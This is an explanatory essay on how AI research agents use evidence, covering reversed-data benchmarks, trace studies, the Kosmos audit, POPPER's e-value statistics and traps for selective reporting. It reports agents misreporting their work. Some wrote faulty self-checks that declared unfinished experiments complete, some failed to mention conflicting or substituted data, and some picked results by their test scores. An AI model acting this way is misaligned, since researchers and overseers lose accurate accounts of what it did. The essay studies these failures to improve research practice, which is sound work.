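A good scientist allows for errors in the data file. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the textbooks are wrong about PECAM1 in tendon, and a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has mixed up two columns. Either would explain why PAX7 appears in the endothelial cells, so after seeing the result the biologist should consider a mix-up ten times as likely as a textbook error. In this experiment, the columns had been mixed up.

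One agent, Claude Sonnet 5, came close to working this out. Zhang and Li had moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells in the data. The agent found the discrepancy, concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered that rods express the gene. This scores as a failure on evidence-grounded accuracy, but it is a sensible response.

Zhang and Li have two replies to this objection. First, most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. A scientist who rejects a measurement should report it and give a reason that others can check, as the astronomers did when they blamed a damaged mirror for the conflicting result from Sobral. Second, some reversals, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, contradict no textbook. Agents followed these reversals in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% for all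 questions.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because it rests on seven questions, and Zhang and Li accept that two of them allow another defensible analysis. Without those two, the Claude agents followed the reversal in 80% of runs, including every run on four questions and none on the fifth. On the 11 questions about the activity of particular genes, they followed it in about 58% of runs. Conflict with known biology therefore probably explains some of the runs in which the agents refused to follow the data. It can't justify their answers in the runs where the evidence was missing, because those runs contained no suspicious measurement to reject.

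Failing to report conflicts is the more serious fault, because surprising data are sometimes right. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which was impossible for periodic crystals under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile for years. The pattern turned out to come from a new kind of ordered material, the quasicrystal, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. If an agent had given the textbook answer without mentioning the conflict, nobody would have known there was anything to investigate.

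### Eighteen questions and four synthetic problems

With only 18 questions, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for how often Opus follows a reversal is 39% to 80%, and for Sonnet it is 30% to 74%. Each question also depends on a single statistic and has an answer in a published study, which makes the answers unusually easy to recall. Agents working on a new question would have less to recall, so the 41% may not apply to them.

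Four problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, come closer to that situation. Their data are simulated, so no published paper contains the answers. The agents scored low because the grader requires every reported number to be close to the true value. Opus solved 42% of its attempts, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none. Zhang and Li therefore compared each agent's answer on reversed data with its own earlier answer, not with the true values.

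One problem is to estimate how much the strength of a contact between two stretches of DNA differs between cases and controls. Swapping the two groups should change only the sign of the difference. Opus estimated 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the swapped data, while the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Both estimates scored zero, although Opus had responded correctly to the swap.

Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed in the right way 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). The agents therefore showed no sign of keeping the same answer regardless of the data. When they had nothing to recall, the main obstacle was imprecise analysis.

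The Claude agents were less reliable at reporting missing evidence. In two of the problems, Zhang and Li scrambled the link between genetic variants and the traits they affect. The agents never pointed this out. They fitted a model as usual and reported finding no effect. That is a fair reading of the scrambled numbers, but it could mislead a reader into thinking the study had tested the question properly.

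### How agents use evidence in longer investigations

Open-ended research rarely has a single answer that an experimenter can reverse, so other researchers have studied the agents' traces, the full logs of their steps. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. The tasks included running molecular simulations, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They ignored evidence in 68% of the analysed traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

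In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation corresponded to six hydrogen atoms, but the same signal in the real spectrum corresponded to only three. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

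Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the traces as well. First, it labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement, and supported each label with a quotation. Then it drew links between the steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. A program searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counted as untested.

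The percentages come from a small part of the 25,000 runs. The paper reports 626 coded traces, while Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619. According to Science News, the 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. A long trace can easily be counted this way even if the agent rarely ignores evidence. If an agent receives 20 results and has a 5% chance of not using each one, it will leave at least one unused in 64% of traces. Some results, such as a list of files, may not need any further use. This could help explain why the rate was higher for routine workflows (82%) than for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%).

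The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations.

To check the coding, three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with Claude on 95.7%. The experts approved nearly everything, which inflates both figures. Two reviewers who each approved a random 96% of items would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version that assumes a chance agreement of 50%, which gives 0.85. The low kappa means that the experts seldom picked out the same errors, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

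The method may also exaggerate how much evidence agents ignore. Claude saw the traces in windows of 20 messages and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. It could therefore miss that an agent used a result much later, or without saying so clearly, and this can make the evidence look ignored. The appendix is also inconsistent. According to one table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after refutation in 41% of traces and GPT-4o in 21%, but the text introducing the analysis gives 4% and 1%. The individual traces are convincing evidence that agents sometimes dismiss their own results, but the rates are rough, and all three models are older than most of those Zhang and Li tested.

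Other work suggests that agents can revise their beliefs in at least some settings. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned and ran tests but never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. Under a protocol that tied each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence, the agent changed its mind in both directions on every task. Such a log is easier to audit, but the log of a single run can't prove that the cited evidence caused the change.

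*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents shared a server for their studies. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. We can't tell whether that is a lot without a count of the claims that needed correcting.

*Position* reports both behaviours in coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. Five agents received a partly false hint, and all five rejected the false part based on the evidence. But one of them defended its own choice of measurement with physics that its data contradicted.

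### Lenient checks of their own work

More recent agents also accept their own results too easily. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists from US national laboratories and elsewhere to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers, and had nine agents carry them out. The agents could see what the scientists required each follow-up to achieve, but none of the 135 submissions met every requirement.

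Lee and colleagues inspected the traces of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. This category includes agents that accepted a result despite contrary evidence and agents that treated a narrow check as proof that the whole task was complete, so 58 is not the number that ignored contrary evidence. In 34 of the traces, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall, or continued with a poorer solution, instead of trying to fix it.

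GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the agent reported that the method missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. It then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing its assigned objective. They do not object to negative findings, and reporting a failure openly is good practice.

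Claude Fable 5's mistake was harder to see. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the schedule instead of the original plan as its list of experiments. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. It could not detect any experiment missing from the schedule, but the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

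## Trying to refute AI-proposed hypotheses

A research agent that checks its own work poorly may still propose good ideas that other people can test. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, a research agent built by Edison Scientific, by checking how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the genes Kosmos had picked for each one.

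In runs of up to 12 hours, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and links every statement in its reports to a paper or an analysis (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Scientists checked 102 of these statements and judged 85.5% of those about data analysis to be accurate, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the results. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

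One of the discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present includes an interpretation with little support. Kosmos was trying to explain why a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes. It predicted that the variant affects the binding sites of 12 regulatory proteins, then checked whether any of the 12 regulates the five nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, was significant at p = 0.042 because it regulates two of the five. Kosmos then described "a plausible protective pathway that reprograms stress-responsive regulatory circuits" in the pancreas. The p-value is weak evidence because it wasn't corrected for testing 12 proteins. The follow-up data that Mitchener and colleagues cite support a role for one of the nearby genes, SSR1, but don't test the role of ATF3.

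### Three hypotheses against random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt each of Kosmos's analyses in a simple form and then ran a null simulation, repeating the analysis thousands of times with random genes from the same dataset. The share of random runs that match or beat the original result serves as a p-value.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
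| Five DNA damage genes predict the response of p53 to radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 sets | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes | Supported |
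| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy | 248 patients | Concordance index of 0.613; hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7% of 5,000 signatures on the index; 37.4% on the ratio | Ambiguous |

The second and third rows are the two halves of a single hypothesis.

The first claim concerned p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. Kosmos proposed that cells whose damage-response genes are more active before radiation will show a stronger p53 response. The correlation in the data was negative, and three quarters of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

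With only four cell lines, this was almost inevitable. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. A perfect correlation, positive or negative, occurs in 2 of the 24 rankings (8.3%), so no result from this dataset could have reached the usual 5% threshold. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "untested" would be more accurate. The model in Balani and Panda's experiment made the same error when it described a study with 24 observations as a clean null.

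CDO1 did much better. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched its correlation, and Nusrat and Nusrat count it as a real discovery, partly because biologists don't usually connect CDO1 with radiation. The strength of this evidence depends on how Kosmos found the gene. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 would correlate this strongly, and an agent that scanned them all could have reported any of those. The evidence is stronger if Kosmos instead chose CDO1 because of earlier research on metabolism and stress, as Nusrat and Nusrat suggest it may have. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos, so the result still needs a held-out test on other cell lines.

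The two measures give different results for the prostate signature. The concordance index is the share of pairs of patients whose order of relapse the score predicts correctly, and guessing would give about 0.5. The signature's value of 0.613 is modest, but few random signatures reached it. The hazard ratio of 2.46 means that each one-unit increase in the score multiplies the risk of relapse by about 2.5. Its conventional p-value was 0.007, which most readers would find convincing, yet more than a third of random signatures had a ratio at least as extreme.

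The comparison of hazard ratios may be unfair to Kosmos, because a ratio per unit depends on how much the score varies. If a random signature's average hardly differs between patients, one unit is a very large change, and the ratio can be extreme even though the signature predicts little. Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe putting the scores on a common scale, so the concordance index is probably the better guide. But the audit made five comparisons, and multiplying by five to correct for this raises the index's p-value from 0.0166 to 0.083, while CDO1's rises only to about 0.02.

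### Why an ordinary p-value can ask the wrong question

The p-value of 0.007 means that a hazard ratio this extreme would arise about 0.7% of the time if the signature had no connection with relapse. In cancer data, this test is very easy to pass. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested signatures that should have been unrelated to survival, including one that recorded the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

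They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random signatures of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random genes, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. Among random signatures with more than 100 genes, over 90% were significant at 0.05. Even a single gene had a 26% chance of being significant.

The reason is that tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and cell division affects the activity of many genes. In these patients, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with a marker of cell division. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for that marker, the signatures lost most of their predictive power. They compare the problem to finding that countries with more televisions per household have longer life expectancy, when both depend on wealth.

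If an agent picked genes at random, about a quarter of them would therefore predict survival, and the agent could write a mechanism for each and claim "statistical support". In Mayo's terms, the test isn't severe, because a false mechanism could easily pass it. Comparing the chosen gene with random genes from the same patients is a stricter test, because cell division strengthens their association with survival just as much.

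But the random genes must resemble the chosen ones in other respects. Nusrat and Nusrat matched the number of genes but treated all genes as interchangeable. Genes in one biological pathway tend to rise and fall together, so their average varies more between patients than the average of 12 unrelated genes. A pathway picked by an agent may beat unrelated genes for that reason alone. Random sets of genes that also rise and fall together would be a fairer comparison.

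### POPPER

Each of these null simulations had to be designed by someone who understood the claim. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, tried to automate this work with a system named POPPER, after the philosopher. It takes a hypothesis in plain English, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), and proceeds in rounds:

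1. A design agent derives a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and proposes a test of it. It sees the names of the available tables and columns and the results of earlier rounds, but not the data.
2. A second model scores the relevance of the test to the hypothesis and rejects tests that score too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds. It stops if the product reaches a threshold fixed in advance or if it has used up its allowance of tests.

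For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions between its protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway and found nothing (p = 1). The second found that ZAP70's activity across tissues correlated with that of genes in the pathway (p = 0.0088). The third attempt produced no p-value. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which took the product past the threshold.

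POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis, in this case that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, and not the hypothesis that the user gives it. Karl Popper would have counted a failed prediction against the user's hypothesis, but in POPPER a failed prediction only slows the build-up of evidence for that hypothesis.

### The mathematics of e-values

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet against the null. A gambler stakes £1 at odds that are fair or worse if the null is true. Turning the £1 into £20 would then take unusual luck, so that result is a reason to doubt the null.

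Vovk and Wang give a family of formulas for converting a p-value into an e-value:

e = κ·p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

Setting κ to 0.5 gives e = 0.5/√p. If the null is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is the area under the curve 0.5/√p from 0 to 1. That area is √1 − √0 = 1, as the definition requires.

Huang and colleagues give the general formula, and their κ for ZAP70 must be 0.5, because a p-value of 1 became an e-value of 0.5. The second test gives 0.5/√0.0088 = 5.33, and multiplying by the earlier 0.5 gives 2.67, the total they report. After the last test the total should be about 61.5, but they report 30.78, half as much. They therefore seem to have counted the attempt without a result as another p-value of 1, which is cautious.

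The e-values can be multiplied if each one averages at most 1 given everything that happened in earlier rounds. The gambler then stakes the whole current sum on each new bet. If the null is true, no bet is expected to increase that sum, so the expected total never exceeds the original £1, no matter when the gambler stops.

This limits how often the total can become large. If a total that averages at most 1 reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible. A system that rejects the null only when the product reaches 20 will therefore reject a true null at most 5% of the time. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α.

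Here is an example with three tests:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 20.8 |

The product passes 20 at the third test, and the system rejects the null. The third p-value would not be significant by itself, but it adds evidence.

Allowing an agent to stop testing at any time reduces statistical power. A single p-value of 0.01 yields an e-value of only 5, and one test alone would need p = 0.000625 to reach 20. Fisher's method, an older way to pool p-values, would combine 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 into about 0.002, whereas their combined e-value of 20.8 corresponds to a p-value of 0.048. But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that their number was fixed beforehand, and an agent that decides when to stop based on the running total violates the second assumption.

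Multiplication also fails if the tests reuse the same evidence. A result with p = 0.04 has an e-value of 2.5, so four copies of it would give 2.5⁴ = 39 and pass the threshold, although the last three add no evidence. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is valid however closely the tests are related. The four copies would average 2.5, the same as the single result. But averaging is much weaker when each test adds new evidence. The three tests in the table would average only 3.06. POPPER multiplies, and relies on its design agent to avoid redundant tests.

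### Error rates, power and human experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in sociology, biology, economics, engineering, the humanities and the study of science. The other collection contains hypotheses about whether particular genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, and provides 22 tables with about 85 million records. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, so the threshold was 10, and mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5.

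Each cell gives the share of false hypotheses that a method accepted, followed by its power, the share of true hypotheses that it accepted.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
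| A general coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER kept false positives close to the limit and found far more true hypotheses than the general agent, which accepted almost no hypotheses about the immune proteins. The results depended heavily on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones, so acceptance was almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. The mathematics was the same, but the smaller model evidently did not supply tests and p-values that met the conditions the mathematics requires.

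A hypothesis that fails to reach the threshold may still be true, but the agent that writes POPPER's summary has instructions to report it as false, even if the agent's own assessment differs. With a power of 58%, this rule would mislabel 42% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two of the interleukin-2 hypotheses by hand. Their error rates and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison of accuracy is weak because only nine of the 18 hypotheses were false, so a single mistake on one of those would change the experts' false-positive rate by 11 percentage points.

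Huang and colleagues also sorted 128 failed runs by cause, using OpenAI's o1 to label them and checking 30 of the labels by hand. The most common fault was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%), followed by choosing ineffective tests (28.1%) and choosing tests that the hypothesis did not imply (17.2%). Bugs and other execution errors accounted for 8.6%. They found one case of invented data or results and no p-hacking. Most failures were therefore errors of reasoning, which are harder to spot than invented data.

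### Where the guarantee stops

The 10% limit depends on the assumption that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well. No formula can guarantee this. If the assumption fails, a test can correctly reject its own null in a way that provides no evidence about the main one.

In one of POPPER's false positives, for the gene RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They do, with a tiny p-value, but this has no bearing on interleukin-2. POPPER converts a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50, so one irrelevant test can outweigh several relevant ones that found nothing.

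The relevance check is meant to prevent this, and removing it roughly quadrupled the false positives for interleukin-2. But the check is done by a language model, which was more lenient than human raters, rating about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant compared with their 77%. The model is also instructed to rate how much a test would support or undermine the hypothesis, whereas the guarantee requires that the test find nothing when the hypothesis is false.

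In the ZAP70 example, a correlation between ZAP70 and genes in the interleukin-2 pathway is certainly relevant, but it could also arise without any regulation, because tissues that contain many T cells will show high activity of every gene that T cells use. Shuffling the columns destroys such background correlations, so the error rates in the table may be too low for real data. A better check would follow the Kosmos audit and run the same tests on random genes in the unshuffled tables. If a quarter of those genes passed, a pass for ZAP70 would be only weak evidence of regulation.

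Another assumption is that the model's training was independent of the data. POPPER hides the data from the design agent, but the tables come from well-known public databases, so the agent could propose tests whose results it learned in training, as with the accounting signals. Shuffled data can't reveal this problem, because it no longer matches what the model learned.

The design agent may also prefer easy tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and must discover a hidden rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will get a yes every time and never discover that the rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would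 reveal the error, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess.

The models often proposed triples that fitted their own guess. Telling them to consider opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already solved 73% without these instructions, so this weakness may have shrunk in newer models. A test that fits the guess can still be useful, because it can refute a guess that is too broad.

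If every test meets POPPER's assumption, a preference for easy tests can't increase false positives. The danger comes from tests, such as the correlation across tissues, that would also succeed under a rival explanation. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should design experiments to discriminate between rival explanations, and objects that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing databases. For example, a laboratory could switch off ZAP70 in T cells and measure their interleukin-2 to find out whether ZAP70 regulates it or the two just occur in the same cell types.

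Converting a p-value to an e-value also can't correct for the searching an agent did to get it. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in the NHANES health survey and another to find none. The first reported that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms, with p = 0.0006. That converts to an e-value of 20.4, enough to pass the 5% threshold in a single step, even though the agent was told to find the link. The second agent reported p = 0.855. The two results conflict less than their p-values make it seem, because the second agent's confidence interval includes the first agent's estimate.

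Leaked data cause a similar problem. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out that AI-written code might accidentally train a model on its test data, which would make the p-values too low for any correction to help.

### Testing thousands of hypotheses

Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, most of the hypotheses a test accepts can be false if few of those it is given are true. If 50 of 1,000 AI-generated hypotheses about interleukin-2 were true, POPPER would, at the rates in the table, accept 29 of the true ones and about 78 of the 950 false ones, so 73% of its discoveries would be false. Huang and colleagues warn about this problem. If every hypothesis given to POPPER were false, every discovery would be false too.

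*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) contrasts POPPER, which guards against error on one hypothesis, with methods that limit the share of false discoveries among many. One such method, e-BH, ranks M hypotheses by e-value and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least M/(kα). To accept 30 of 1,000 hypotheses with an expected 10% of them false, the 30th e-value would have to reach 333. POPPER stops testing a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 10, so it would have to test promising hypotheses for much longer and find new evidence to do so.

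### Recording beliefs before and after the evidence

In July 2026, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which ties an agent's beliefs to evidence and, unlike POPPER, can count a hypothesis as refuted. The agent must register each hypothesis with a probability that it is true and a reason for that probability, then state a new probability after each piece of evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it must shelve any that it cannot test further. The log is permanent, so the agent can't quietly drop a failed idea or present a late one as its original prediction.

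Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi, who designed the protocol, tested it on three problems in materials science. In each, the agent had to work out which crystal structures a fixed machine-learning model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable for a family of compounds, and why. In one problem, the agent gave a textbook electronic mechanism a probability of 0.50, which the evidence reduced to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The probability of another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. This agent responded to evidence better than the agents in the previous section that ignored refutations.

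However, every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

The origins of the hypotheses somewhat support the first reading. New ideas started at 0.35 on average, refinements of earlier ones at 0.70, and combinations of earlier ones at 0.81. The favourites were therefore mostly built from ideas that had already passed some tests. The agent also ran a held-out test of its final rule for each problem by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

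But the average combination started above 0.8, the threshold for a "supported" verdict, before the agent attached any evidence to it. An unbroken record is also a little suspicious, because if ten hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, all ten will be true only about 11% of the time. Either the agent's initial probabilities for its best ideas were too low or its tests were too weak. The log isn't enough to tell which, because the agent chose the tests, judged whether each result was trustworthy and decided how much to change its own belief.

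Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest handing some of these judgements to a program or an independent auditor. A researcher could also test the second reading by giving the agent a hypothesis known to be false, registered at 0.9, and checking whether the agent lowers that figure.

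## Finding selective reporting in agent-written papers

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol keeps a permanent record of an agent's failed ideas. Most research papers come without such a record, so readers can't tell how many experiments the author discarded. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) set traps for two open-source research agents to see whether they report machine-learning experiments selectively. One, Agent Laboratory, helps scientists carry out their own ideas, with as much or as little human involvement as they want. The other, The AI Scientist v2, needs no human involvement and explores a branching tree of experiments. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

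### An invented task with four traps

The models behind the agents might have been trained on any well-known benchmark, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either follows a hidden rule or breaks it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agent had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples, test the program and write a paper about it.

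The first trap tested whether agents would pick easy benchmarks, which make a method look more accurate. Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Each dataset had a previous best score, which was higher for easier datasets. Each agent had to pick four datasets, and repeated this planning stage 1,000 times with the scores shown beside the names and 1,000 times without them.

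Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of the runs with scores, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would produce that set once in 4,845 tries. This practice is careless, but it doesn't favour easy datasets because the list was in random order. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 plans, and 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. This preference would make its methods look accurate, but not necessarily better than earlier ones, because high previous scores are harder to beat.

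The second trap tested for leakage, which occurs when an agent uses the test data while developing its method. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had seen the test labels.

Neither agent peeked in 20 runs, but the trap revealed that in two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's, the agent had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned this, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out. Four of the seven runs had scores that were impossible on the supplied test set (three of 100% and one of 97.5%). The other three scores were close to the ceiling or below it, so a reader looking only for impossible scores would have missed them.

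To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of success. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then flipped labels so that one measure fell more than the other. An agent could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

The agents' choices mostly seemed arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was higher or lower than the colour measure. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which was higher, in the other three. Those three runs look like selective reporting, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either agent misused metrics deliberately. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs.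 In 16 it reported neither and substituted others, such as the loss on the training data.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems run several experiments and use a scoring step to decide which to develop further or report. Good practice is to make this choice using the training data and a separate validation set, and to check the test score only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues found that the scoring step in both systems had access to the test scores.

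To find out whether test scores affected which experiment each system chose, they took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, and candidate 5 had the worst. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both conditions. Each system made 200 choices in each condition.

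| Candidate | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best in training and validation) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst in training and validation) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

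The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing candidate 5 to choosing it about half the time. Candidate 5 had poor training and validation scores but an excellent test score, which should have signaled a possible mistake or lucky result. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose candidate 1 most often. Unlike in the p-hacking experiments, no user had pressed either system for a good result. Developers could remove much of this bias by hiding the test scores until the agent has made its choice.

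### How much the best of ten exaggerates

The reversed scores show that the selectors respond to test results, but they don't show how much this inflates a published number. The inflation depends on how many methods the agent tries and how noisy the scores are.

Suppose that an agent tries ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and that chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A test with 500 questions has about this much noise, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) is 0.0205. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

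expected best score = 70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73.1%

The agent would therefore report an improvement of about three points over a 70% baseline, even though all ten methods are equally good. The best score would exceed 70% in about 999 of 1,000 such searches. With 100 methods, the expected best score rises to about 75%.

When methods are tested on the same questions, the chance errors in their scores are partly correlated, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess for ten methods falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. A larger test set also reduces the excess. With 10,000 examples, the number in Luo and colleagues' test set, the excess from sampling noise would be only about 0.7 points.

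The noise can be larger than this in practice. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a coding agent's score on 58 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks between runs. The best of ten equally good agents would then appear to solve about 2.4 tasks more than their true average, or 4 percentage points. Three of the paper's modified agents led their initial comparisons, but on new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and the largest didn't hold up in a test across code repositories.

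Reusing one dataset can exaggerate gains even when the improvement is real. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using data from one year, and their gains shrank by two thirds on a later year's data. The highest scores also came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, so the paper recommends checking the runs before ranking them.

### Why a reviewer needs the discarded runs

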